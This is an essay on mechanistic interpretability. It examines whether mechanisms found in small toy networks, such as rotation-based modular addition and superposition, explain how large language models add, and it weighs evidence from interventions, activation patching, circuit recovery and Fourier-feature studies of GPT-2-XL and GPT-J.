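The MIT bag model in physics is a closer parallel to the toy model of superposition than the orbit is. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, is well confirmed but extremely hard to solve at low energies, so physicists sometimes picture a particle such as the proton as a hard bag in which quarks move freely. This bag model is inspired by the theory but is not a model of it. Reutlinger and colleagues count it as autonomous but leave open what kind of understanding it provides. The toy model of superposition is related to gradient descent on real text in a similar way. Its designers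 kept what they took to be the crucial ingredients, but no derivation connects it to the full problem.

### What a theorem guarantees

Superposition also has considerable mathematical support. Compressed sensing guarantees that we can recover a list of n numbers, only k of them nonzero, from a constant times k × ln(n/k) suitable measurements. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, this is about 69 times the constant, far fewer than 10,000.

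*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* analyzes the toy network's own formula when each feature is either on or off. It proves that a network with a d-dimensional layer can very probably identify the active features, even when their expected number is of the order of d/log n, as long as the features' directions overlap little and spread almost evenly through the space.

These results hold whatever any network does, which is a strength in mathematics but means they can't serve as the embedding theory. Newtonian mechanics, by contrast, has implications about planets that observation could have refuted. The recovery theorems show what follows if a layer has suitable directions, but not that training will produce them. In this respect they resemble the gas mathematics in the income model.

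Compressed sensing also has demanding conditions. It assumes we know how the list was compressed, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for its own setup with random directions, but that the paper gives no practical decoder that achieves it. Shi and colleagues note that the guarantees also depend on how the feature values are distributed and how much error we allow.

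A theorem can do more if it is about training. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that bounds on how well networks generalise help to explain why more data helps, even though the bounds are loose. It also says that proofs that an algorithm converges in simple settings motivate using it in complex ones. Giving a reason to use an algorithm is still much less than predicting what it will learn.

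### The case that a theory is forming

The best evidence comes from modular addition. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin *Probability-Signature Dynamics* by noting that a network can represent modular addition with waves, but that this doesn't imply training must discover them. They set out to derive the waves from the training data without assuming them.

In addition modulo 7, knowing only that the first number is 3 leaves all seven answers equally likely, but the answer is always the second number shifted by 3. Wang and colleagues show that when the weights are still small, statistics of this kind supply the leading term in the equations for how the weights change. Shifting by 3 and then by 2 gives the same result as shifting by 2 and then by 3, so the matrices that represent shifts commute and share a set of basic patterns. These patterns are waves, because shifting a wave changes its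 phase but not its shape.

Each neuron has one list of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the answers. If û, v̂ and ŵ are the strengths of the wave with frequency r in those lists, then approximately

dû/dt = C ŵ v̂* − λû

with matching equations for v̂ and ŵ. The strengths are complex numbers, which record phase as well as size, and the star reverses the phase. C is a constant, and λ is the strength of weight decay. No other frequency appears in the equation, so each one develops independently. Because each strength grows with the product of the other two, a frequency with a favourable start pulls ahead. Weight decay suppresses neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough.

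They also varied the weight decay in networks trained with 10% of the labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training examples, including the wrong ones, and failed on unseen pairs. At 0.0001 it still memorised the wrong labels but also learned to add. At 0.0005 it learned to add without memorising the wrong labels, and at 0.001 it didn't converge. A dispositionalist needs an account of how the tendency to memorise and the tendency to learn waves combine, and these results begin to provide one for this one network.

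Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, reached a related result with a different method. He defines a quantity called energy, which each hidden neuron's weights climb during one stage of training. For a two-layer network whose neurons square their input, he proves that when the modulus is odd, every peak of the energy is a wave with a single frequency. The amount of data determines whether these peaks survive or give way to features that don't generalise, and Tian reports that the predicted boundary between memorising and generalising fits his experiments well.

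There is also an approximate theory of the period after memorisation, which *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulates for modular addition. The simulated network has exactly zero training loss throughout, but it begins to generalise after about 1,000 steps and its representations become circular.

These derivations come close to embedding the small networks they describe. They let us predict roughly what should happen when we change the amount of data or the weight decay, which nobody can do for the checkerboard. But they are recent and hold under restrictive conditions. Wang and colleagues' derivation covers two-layer networks with small weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero, which the ReLU is not. The leading terms become less reliable as the weights grow.

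Simon and colleagues argue that a much broader theory is emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". Their best example concerning size is a rule for adjusting training settings to the width of a network. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and its best value is normally different in wider networks. Under the rule, the best value stays nearly constant, so engineers can tune a narrow network and use the same setting in a wide one. However, only the training setting transfers, and the wide network might still use a different mechanism.

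The loss of large models also follows regular laws. Within a family of architectures, it falls as a power law in compute, data and network size. Simon and colleagues compare such regularities to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. An astronomer with only Kepler's laws would know that orbits are ellipses but couldn't calculate Jupiter's effect on the Earth.

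Researchers have found that networks trained on different images, for different objectives and even on different kinds of input develop similar representations, and that larger and better-performing networks are more similar. If their mechanisms are also similar, that would be the strongest reason to extend results from one network to another. But recent work that Simon and colleagues cite shows that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity.

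### The case against

Researchers can solve networks that are linear in their inputs or in their weights, but Simon and colleagues write that for networks that are linear in neither, "no unified framework has emerged". They add that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in the scaling laws across realistic settings, and that there is no adequate theory of the structure in natural data, which is what a language model learns from. They expect that extending present results to language models will take considerable time, and hope in the meantime for "local theories" of particular pieces.

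Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem. Without that definition, it is hard to see how a theory could predict which features will share directions in superposition.

Learning mechanics may also leave open which mechanism a particular model uses, because it mainly describes aggregate quantities, such as the loss averaged over many examples. A theory could predict a language model's loss on arithmetic to three decimal places without showing how the model adds. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology, so even on their hopeful view, researchers would still need to examine particular models.

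They also expect the mature theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". That would be a serious problem for embedding, because the toy model has to be a model of the theory. If the theory were true of large language models but not of a network with five features in two dimensions, that network would still be autonomous.

People extended a prediction about superposition to adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Because overlapping features interfere with each other, they expected this training to always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. On simple tasks with capacity to spare, adversarial training can lead the network to represent more features. These measurements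 rely on sparse autoencoders, so any faults in that method could affect the results. Still, the original prediction described a plausible tendency, but without a law for how it combines with other tendencies.

The optimistic case is therefore strong for a narrow family of small networks but weak for language models. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* says only that the mechanism it studies "may extend to more general tasks". The modular-addition network and the toy model of superposition are still autonomous as models of a language model, and for now they provide how-possibly explanations of its behavior. Direct evidence from the language model could change that, even without a general theory.

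### Present but not responsible

Even if researchers find the mechanism from a small network inside a large one, they might not have explained anything the large model does. Verreault-Julien (2023) shows why in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, a reply to Reutlinger and colleagues and to the philosopher James Nguyen.

Nguyen argues that the checkerboard, properly interpreted, represents real cities accurately. If the residents of a city have weak preferences for neighbours like themselves, the city is susceptible to segregation. The city remains susceptible even when other causes interfere, just as a smoker is susceptible to lung cancer whether or not the disease develops. Nguyen therefore thinks the model plausibly provides a how-actually explanation.

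Verreault-Julien agrees that weak preferences have the power to produce segregation and that cities are segregated, but he denies that weak preferences are the reason. Surveys suggest that many people want more than a modest share of similar neighbours, and discrimination in housing may be enough by itself to segregate cities. Cities would probably still be segregated if nobody had the weak preferences. In his other example, someone smashes a well-wrapped, fragile mug with enormous force, and it breaks, but not because it was fragile.

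So p and q can both be true while "p because q" is false and only ◇(p because q) holds. A how-possibly explanation may therefore satisfy the veridicality condition too, so the condition can't separate how-possibly from how-actually explanations, contrary to what Reutlinger and colleagues suppose. A how-actually explanation also requires "p because q" to be true.

The counterpart in a language model would be a model that places numbers on circles and has everything needed to rotate them, but actually gets its sums from memorised answers. We could describe the circles perfectly, but they would not be the reason the model's sums were correct. Similarly, a layer might store features in superposition while one of its neurons responds to two unrelated things because of an accident of its starting weights.

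Something like this probably happens during the training of small networks. When the rotation circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network was only partly formed, the network could answer the training pairs without it because it had memorised their answers.

Verreault-Julien asks whether the phenomenon would have occurred without the proposed cause. This test works well for detecting structures that do nothing, but it can mislead when there is a backup. If a model computes sums by rotation and a second mechanism takes over when researchers disable the rotation, the sums stay correct even though rotation had been producing them. Verreault-Julien acknowledges that segregation, too, may have several sufficient causes at once. In a network, researchers can disable both mechanisms, separately and together, and see when the sums go wrong, which they can't do in a city.

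## What evidence shows that a possible mechanism is the actual one

Suppose a language model answers 36 + 59 correctly, and someone proposes that it does this by combining rotations, as Nanda and colleagues' small network does. At first this is only a how-possibly explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether more evidence can turn it into a how-actually one.

Many philosophers see the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations as one of degree. Verreault-Julien quotes Resnik, who calls the difference "quantitative" because empirical support comes in degrees, and Craver, who describes how-possibly models as "only loosely constrained conjectures" about a mechanism. Brandon's scale of evidential support also fits this view, as does Hempel's series of explanations, which runs from potential ones through more or less well supported ones to true ones. On this view, a how-possibly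 explanation is an early stage of a how-actually explanation, and evidence turns it into one.

On Verreault-Julien's view, the claim that a mechanism is possible and the claim that it is actual are separate, and neither becomes the other. Evidence about what is actual still helps to show what is possible. Researchers might find signs of rotation in the language model that are too weak to show that its sums depend on rotation but strong enough to show that they could. Evidence that a mechanism is possible gives much weaker support to the claim that it is actual, just as a locksmith can show a jury that a burglar could have picked a lock without showing that the burglar did.

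Both sides are partly right. Our confidence that this particular language model combines rotations can grow by degrees, and a mechanism that training produces under many conditions is more likely to be found in an unexamined network than one that appeared once. But most of the evidence that could raise our confidence has to come from the model itself. Someone who thinks only in degrees may keep collecting results from small networks and believe they are getting closer to knowing how the language model adds, although none of those experiments could have shown that it adds in some other way.

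Both views also tend to treat an explanation as having one fixed level of detail. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to the context in which someone asks for an explanation and to how abstractly the phenomenon is described. Tiger bush is vegetation that grows in regular bands, and idealised simulations can produce patterns that look very similar. We might ask why vegetation forms bands at all, or why the bands on one hillside are as far apart as they are, and a simulation could answer one of these questions much better than the other.

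If Bokulich is right, how abstract an explanation is doesn't determine whether it is actual. Researchers could establish that a language model represents numbers as waves while still only conjecturing how its neurons combine those waves. The detail in a diagram that assigns a job to every neuron isn't evidence that the model works that way, though it may make the diagram look more like a how-actually explanation.

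The remaining gap is the lack of a link between the small network and the language model. The gap is still there even though the small network is no longer very opaque. The language model's opacity matters mainly because it makes the link hard to find.

### Five things to establish

*How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. The distinction matters for testing. A bare proof that networks can add would give researchers nothing to look for in the language model, but a worked-out mechanism has parts and consequences. To show that it is the actual mechanism, they need to establish five things about the target model:

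1. The parts that the mechanism needs are present.
2. Interventions on those parts change the model's behaviour as the mechanism predicts.
3. The mechanism accounts for a stated share of the behaviour.
4. Rival mechanisms predict something different, and their predictions fail.
5. The result holds for stated inputs and stated models.

Each of these can be true while the next is false, so a study that stops partway has left a particular mistake open.

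Philosophers of mechanism call the search for a mechanism's parts "decomposition and localisation". *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how researchers divide a system's behaviour into component functions and then have to show that something in the system performs each one. To add by rotation, a network needs parts that represent each number as waves, combine the waves and turn the result into an answer. Researchers who find waves in a language model have located only the first of these functions.

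A network may contain every part of a proposed mechanism without using them to produce its answer. Millière and Buckner cite three conditions for a pattern of activations to count as representing a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. If researchers change the activations that encode 36 so that they encode 37, and the model then answers 96 instead of 95, they have evidence that the pattern meets the other two.

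### Interventions with a predicted direction

If researchers disable part of a model and it performs worse, this may show only that damaging a model hurts its performance. A good intervention tests a more specific prediction than a drop in performance.

Millière and Buckner describe a method called iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property from the activations, remove the directions it uses, train another classifier on what is left, and repeat. Once such classifiers can no longer predict the property, the researchers check whether the model has become worse at its task. If it has, the model was probably using the information they removed.

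Ravfogel and colleagues varied this method by changing the information instead of removing it. They tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose the right form of a verb. In "The keys that the man holds are heavy", for example, "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man" is closer. The researchers altered the representation of the missing verb so that it encoded a position either inside or outside the relative clause. If the model uses clause boundaries, it should make more mistakes after the first change and fewer after the second. Random damage would hardly ever improve the answers, so finding both effects would be much more informative than finding a general decline in accuracy.

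### Swapping states between runs

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, can also test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. Researchers write down the algorithm's intermediate steps and propose where the network stores the result of each. They replace one of these results with its value from another run, in both the network and the algorithm, and compare the two answers. Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

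Suppose a model adds three numbers, and researchers hypothesize that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal. They run it on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 6 + 1 + 5, then copy the state that supposedly holds the subtotal from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the subtotal should now be 7, and the model should add 4 to get 11. If the answer remains 9, the model isn't using this state, or has a backup. If the answer is 12, the copied state also contains the third number.

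Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. At 100%, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network with respect to those swaps, and at anything lower it is an approximate one. There are usually too many possible swaps to try them all, so researchers test a sample. Some swaps are uninformative. If the second run had been 4 + 1 + 5, for example, the subtotals would have been equal, and both the hypothesis and its denial would have predicted 9.

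Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues used language models trained further on texts about draining beakers of coloured liquid. One text described draining one beaker, and another described draining a different one. The researchers combined parts of the internal states from the two runs into a state that matched no actual text but implied that both beakers were empty. The model's continuations from this combined state were consistent with two empty beakers more often than those from either original state, although not always.

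Li and colleagues also tried the intervention on a similarly complex network with random weights, and it failed. This control matters because a powerful enough intervention could add the information to the network instead of revealing what was already there.

A swap can change the output as predicted without revealing the mechanism the model actually uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, mention a warning by Makelov and colleagues that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. In that case we have learned only that the model could work this way, which is still a how-possibly explanation, though now of the right model.

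### How much the mechanism accounts for

A model might use rotation and still get most of its sums right by other means. To measure how much a circuit contributes, researchers disable everything outside it and calculate the share of the model's performance that remains:

R = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The share of a model's performance that a circuit recovers is (F(C) − F(∅))/(F(M) − F(∅)), where F measures performance, M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit working, and ∅ is the model with the circuit disabled too. If the whole model gets 95% of sums right, the circuit alone gets 78%, and the model with everything disabled gets 10% by guessing, the circuit recovers (78 − 10)/(95 − 10), or 80%. If the circuit alone got only 30% right, it would recover about 24%. Interventions on it might still have exactly the predicted effects, but "this model gives correct sums because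 it combines rotations" would be a poor summary.

How much of a model's performance a circuit recovers depends on the measure. Researchers often measure how far the correct answer outscores a wrong one. Suppose this lead is 2 on every sum for the whole model and 0 for the disabled model. A circuit with a lead of 4 on half the sums and 0 on the rest also averages 2, so it recovers 100% on average, even though it scores the right and wrong answers equally on half the sums. A study should report the spread as well as the average. It should also say how it disabled the parts outside the circuit, since setting activations to zero and replacing them with typical values can give different results.

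Full recovery also doesn't show that the circuit is all there is. A model might have a rotation circuit and a table of memorised sums, either of which would be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a stricter condition called completeness. For every set of parts K within the circuit, the difference

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where "\ K" means that researchers have removed those parts. If K is an essential part of the rotation circuit, removing it ruins the circuit's sums, but the whole model still gets them right from its table. The large difference reveals that the circuit is missing something.

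A related condition, minimality, excludes unnecessary parts. Every part must make a substantial difference to the circuit's performance, at least after researchers have removed some of the others. Other parts may have to be removed first because one mechanism can back up another. If a circuit contains both the rotations and the table, removing one part of the rotation mechanism does not reduce performance until the table is also removed.

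These conditions are demanding. A circuit with 20 parts has more than a million possible sets K, so nobody tests them all for a large circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that faithfulness to the model's behaviour, completeness and minimality trade off against each other, and that there may be no circuit that satisfies all three. Researchers therefore have good reason to publish the scores instead of announcing that they have found "the" circuit.

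### Evidence against rivals

An explanation can account for nearly all of a model's behaviour and still be wrong, as the Clock formula did for Yip and colleagues' Pizza network. Researchers therefore need observations that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

Some of these observations can be made without looking inside the model. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers undervalue behaviour as evidence about mechanisms. They recommend studying edge cases, patterns of breakdown and other behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms. A model that adds digit by digit and loses a carry would give 85 for 36 + 59. One that relies on memorised sums should do worse on sums that rarely appear in its training text. A model that combines too few rotations should sometimes prefer a particular wrong answer some distance from the right one, as the near misses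 in modular addition suggest. Such errors don't prove which mechanism a model uses, but they are easy to collect and can rule out a mechanism before researchers start patching.

Bayes' rule tells us how much an observation should change our minds. In its odds form, it says

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | rotation) / P(evidence | rival)

where P(evidence | rotation) is the probability of making the observation if the model does combine rotations. The numbers in this table are invented, and both rows start from even odds between rotation and memorised sums.

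| Evidence | Probability if rotation | Probability if memorised | Ratio | Probability of rotation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activations contain waves | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Shifting a wave changes the answer by the predicted amount | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |

We would expect to find waves if the model combined rotations, but they are also fairly likely if it uses memorised sums, perhaps because waves help with dates or times of day. If the model combined rotations, the intervention result would be no more likely than the waves. It is stronger evidence for rotation only because it would be surprising if the model used memorised sums.

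The ratio depends on which rival explanation we compare. The Clock and the Pizza both need waves, so if those are the two candidates, the ratio for finding waves is 1 and the odds don't change. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began by giving rotation a 10% chance would raise it only to 50% after the intervention in the table. Small networks can legitimately affect the result here, because they give people a reason to start with higher odds.

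Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Ten probes that find the same waves in neighbouring layers may provide little more evidence than one. But findings can also support an explanation jointly when neither does so alone, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation. Suppose ten frequencies are equally likely, and researchers find the same one in the representation of the inputs and in the calculation of the answer. If the two are unrelated, the probability of finding this frequency in both places is 1/100. If the model combines rotations to turn the input waves into the answer, the frequencies have to match, and the probability is 1/10. The match is therefore ten times more likely if the model combines rotations, although each finding on its own is equally likely either way.

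The calculation's one serious weakness is that it only compares rotation with memorised sums. To find the probability that rotation is the mechanism, we would need to know how likely the evidence is under every other mechanism, including those nobody has thought of. The Clock had no published alternative for modular addition in transformers for about a year, until the Pizza was proposed. Exact percentages would be misleading, but we can still use the rule to decide which experiments are worth doing.

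### Which inputs and which models

If all the tests described so far succeeded on two-digit sums written in digits, in one version of one model, they would support a how-actually explanation of those answers. The same model might use a different mechanism for four-digit numbers, for sums written in words, such as "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", or for word problems about apples.

A mechanism found in one model may not be the one that another model uses, or that the same model uses at a different stage of training. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, switched during training from memorizing answers to computing them with rotations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the search for representations and algorithms that recur across many models has had mixed results.

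A narrow claim can be a complete how-actually explanation. For example, evidence might show that one model answers two-digit sums in a particular format by combining rotations, while the claim that language models add this way is still a conjecture. It is a problem when a paper tests the narrow claim but its title states the broad one.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

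Several explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues investigated this with networks small enough that they could systematically list and check candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wanted to know which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses to compute XOR.

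They first looked for circuits by testing every possible part of the network as a network in its own right, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that each neuron could be computing, counting only combinations consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

One neuron can have two interpretations, because nothing in the neuron itself determines which activations count as "on". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, ½ when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count every activation above ¼ as "on", and AND if we count only those above ¾.

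Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to the network. They chose two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The other checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1. For each algorithm, they searched for ways to map its intermediate results onto neurons and kept only the mappings that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

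The researchers trained more networks and found that the main example was not unusual in having many explanations. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which they found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

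When researchers cut out a circuit and run it alone, they learn that this part of the network could compute XOR by itself. The 85 circuits are therefore 85 how-possibly explanations, and the test cannot show which of them the intact network relies on. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they come from interventions on the intact network. There were only two algorithms, so many of the mappings must share one and differ in where they locate it. Méloux and colleagues count these differences in location as conflicts too, but it is more damaging that both algorithms achieved perfect scores.

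XOR is also a weak test of an explanation, because it has only four combinations of inputs. More complex behaviour should rule out more candidates, and to some extent it did. When the researchers trained networks to compute more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly from one gate to four, but not beyond that.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it, so the whole network must have at least that many. This shows that size alone doesn't solve the problem. The result applies only to the weaker test, in which a circuit runs alone.

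Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from their networks, but reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why. Their own conclusion about language models is still a how-possibly one, however. They have shown that incompatible explanations can meet these criteria, but someone would have to compare explanations of a particular language model to show that this happens in that model.

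### Mappings that do the work themselves

A mapping matches the network's activations to values in the algorithm. If the mapping can be any function, it may itself perform the computation that researchers are trying to find in the network.

In the example with three numbers, suppose the layer only stores the first two numbers, and the model adds everything up later. We could define a mapping that reads both numbers, adds them and calls the result "the subtotal in this layer". When researchers copy both numbers from 6 + 1 + 5 into the run on 2 + 3 + 4, the model answers 11, as the subtotal hypothesis predicts. The interchange intervention succeeds although the addition hasn't happened yet. In general, if a layer preserves the inputs, we can read off anything that can be calculated from them, so unrestricted mappings make it very easy to fit an algorithm to the model.

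One reply is to restrict mappings to simple ones, for example by requiring each value to correspond to a position along a single direction. This rules out some false claims. If a layer stores A and B in separate neurons, no single direction separates the inputs for which XOR is 1 from those for which it is 0, so we can't claim that the layer has already computed XOR. But if a layer stores each number as a simple quantity, the sum of two numbers is also a position along a direction, so we could still claim that the layer has computed the subtotal. The restriction also assumes that networks store information in simple ways, so it could exclude the true explanation of a network that doesn't.

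Besides restricting a mapping, researchers can compare how well it works on trained and untrained networks, as Li and colleagues did with a random-weight control. If it works just as well on the untrained network, training can't be what makes it fit. Researchers can also fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on very different ones. In the example, they could check whether the proposed subtotal state is the same for 6 + 1 and 3 + 4 before applying any elaborate mapping. If it isn't, the layer contains more than a subtotal.

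### Choosing among explanations that pass

A pragmatic reply is that we may not need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who responded to the warning about dormant pathways partly by arguing that an explanation is still useful if it lets us predict and control the model. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change an output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model answered 95, because two explanations may allow the same control while giving different accounts of what happened.

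Williams and colleagues doubt more generally that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can describe the same process in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and the best description depends on the purpose. They recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This explains why "the model combines rotations" and a list of the neurons involved are compatible. The two XOR algorithms still conflict, because they are incompatible descriptions of the same steps at the same level.

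*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that a network's internal structure provides a unique ideal explanation, and that a good explanation must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. Explanations should meet this requirement, but a unique ideal helps little if researchers' tests can't identify it. Méloux and colleagues suggest tests that would come closer to identifying it. These tests require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

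In response to the dispute over group multiplication, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing among valid explanations by their virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One such virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score, which is its fit to the data minus its complexity. If the rotation explanation fails to predict the model's answers to sums above 100, we can add "except above 100, where the model uses memorised sums", but this raises the score only if it improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

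Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value simplicity, but Méloux and colleagues question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more component. They report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure it. Explanations can rank differently depending on whether simplicity is measured by the number of parts, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Training also doesn't guarantee a simple network, and the small networks for modular addition contained extra circles and leftover noise that a tidy explanation would omit. Simplicity is a sensible tie-breaker, but new predictions are better evidence. If an explanation built from two-digit sums correctly predicts the effect of an intervention on three-digit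 sums, it has passed a test it could easily have failed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, the method behind the accuracy guarantees in that dispute, because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees like these for much larger models, so researchers who study arithmetic in language models rely mostly on probes, ablations and swaps.

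## How language models add: testing the mechanism from small networks

Nanda and colleagues' main network had to learn a single table of 12,769 sums, in which every number was an arbitrary symbol and the answers wrapped round at 113. A language model's training text includes 36 and 59 in prices, dates and page numbers, and when the model is asked to add them, the sum doesn't wrap. This changes the explanandum. A modular sum is only a position on a circle, but an ordinary sum also has a size. If we know only where 36 + 59 falls on a circle of ten places, we know that the answer ends in 5, but not whether it is 95 or 9,995.

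Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that training on text first affects what a network learns when it is trained to add. They trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model from 2019, to add two numbers up to 260. A copy that had already been through its usual training on text reached 99.74% accuracy on sums it hadn't seen, and its activations contained waves at a few frequencies, much like those in the small networks. A copy that started from random weights reached 94.44% and had no such waves, and its wrong answers were often off by exactly one.

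Training on sums alone produces waves when the sums wrap around, but it didn't do so here. GPT-2-XL got its waves from training on text. They seem to help a great deal, because a much smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from random weights, but 100% when the researchers gave it fixed number representations from a model trained on text. This makes it difficult to extend the theories of Wang and colleagues or Tian to language models, because those theories derive the waves from the table of modular sums, and a language model's waves seem to have a different origin.

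### Waves in the representations of numbers

Zhou and colleagues found that the strongest short waves in GPT-2-XL have periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it has the same value at 5, 15 and 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion parameters, on every whole number from 0 to 360. They too found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, they also found a direction along which the activations grow roughly in proportion to the number. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

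helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C, fitted to the data, turns these nine values into a full set of activations. A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, and here four circles share one line. Similar helices also fitted the activations of Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024). Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten, not solely because of the data.

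The small networks' frequencies varied with the random starting weights, and each frequency alone could separate all 113 answers, though some only narrowly. By contrast, periods of 2, 5 and 10 recur across language models, presumably because people write numbers in base ten, and even together these periods don't distinguish 85 from 95.

Finding waves is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because any list of values can be written as a sum of enough waves. The informative result is that a few waves capture so much.

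### 36 + 59, step by step

On Zhou and colleagues' account, GPT-2-XL would add 36 and 59 like this:

1. It represents both numbers with waves of several periods. On a circle of ten places, 36 lies at 6 and 59 lies at 9.
2. Long waves raise the scores of all the numbers near 95.
3. Short waves raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder. The wave of period 2 favours odd numbers, the wave of period 5 favours multiples of 5, and the wave of period 10 favours numbers that end in 5.
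4. The scores add up, and 95 has the highest total.

They call step 2 approximation and step 3 classification. They also read off the model's provisional answer at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, these answers were rarely right but often within 10 of the right answer.

The table shows scores for a few candidates c, calculated with the small networks' formula, cos(2π(95 − c)/T), using Kantamneni and Tegmark's four periods with equal weights.

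| Candidate c | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| **95** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4** |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Adding up waves to pick out one answer, with short waves to sharpen the choice, is just what the small networks do.

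But the waves in the table can't separate 95 from 195, and they barely separate 95 from 85. The model needs something else to get the size right, such as the straight line in the helix or a wave with a period longer than 100. The modular network has nothing equivalent, because its numbers have no size. The table also starts from the waves for 95, so it leaves out the hardest part of the calculation, getting from the waves for 36 and 59 to the waves for their sum.

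Researchers can use the method in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how a language model computes a single sum. They replace the model's feed-forward layers with more interpretable components trained to approximate them, then graph the steps by which this "replacement model" reaches its answer. If the graph has one path for the sum's approximate size and another for its last digit, researchers still have to intervene on the original model to find out whether it works the same way.

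### Whether the models use the waves

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out either the long or the short waves from parts of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. Without a filter, the model got 99.7% of the sums right.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors are stronger evidence for the account than the drop in accuracy. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward layers tended to produce answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing the short waves from attention produced answers that were off by less than 6. The account predicts both patterns, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce two such different ones.

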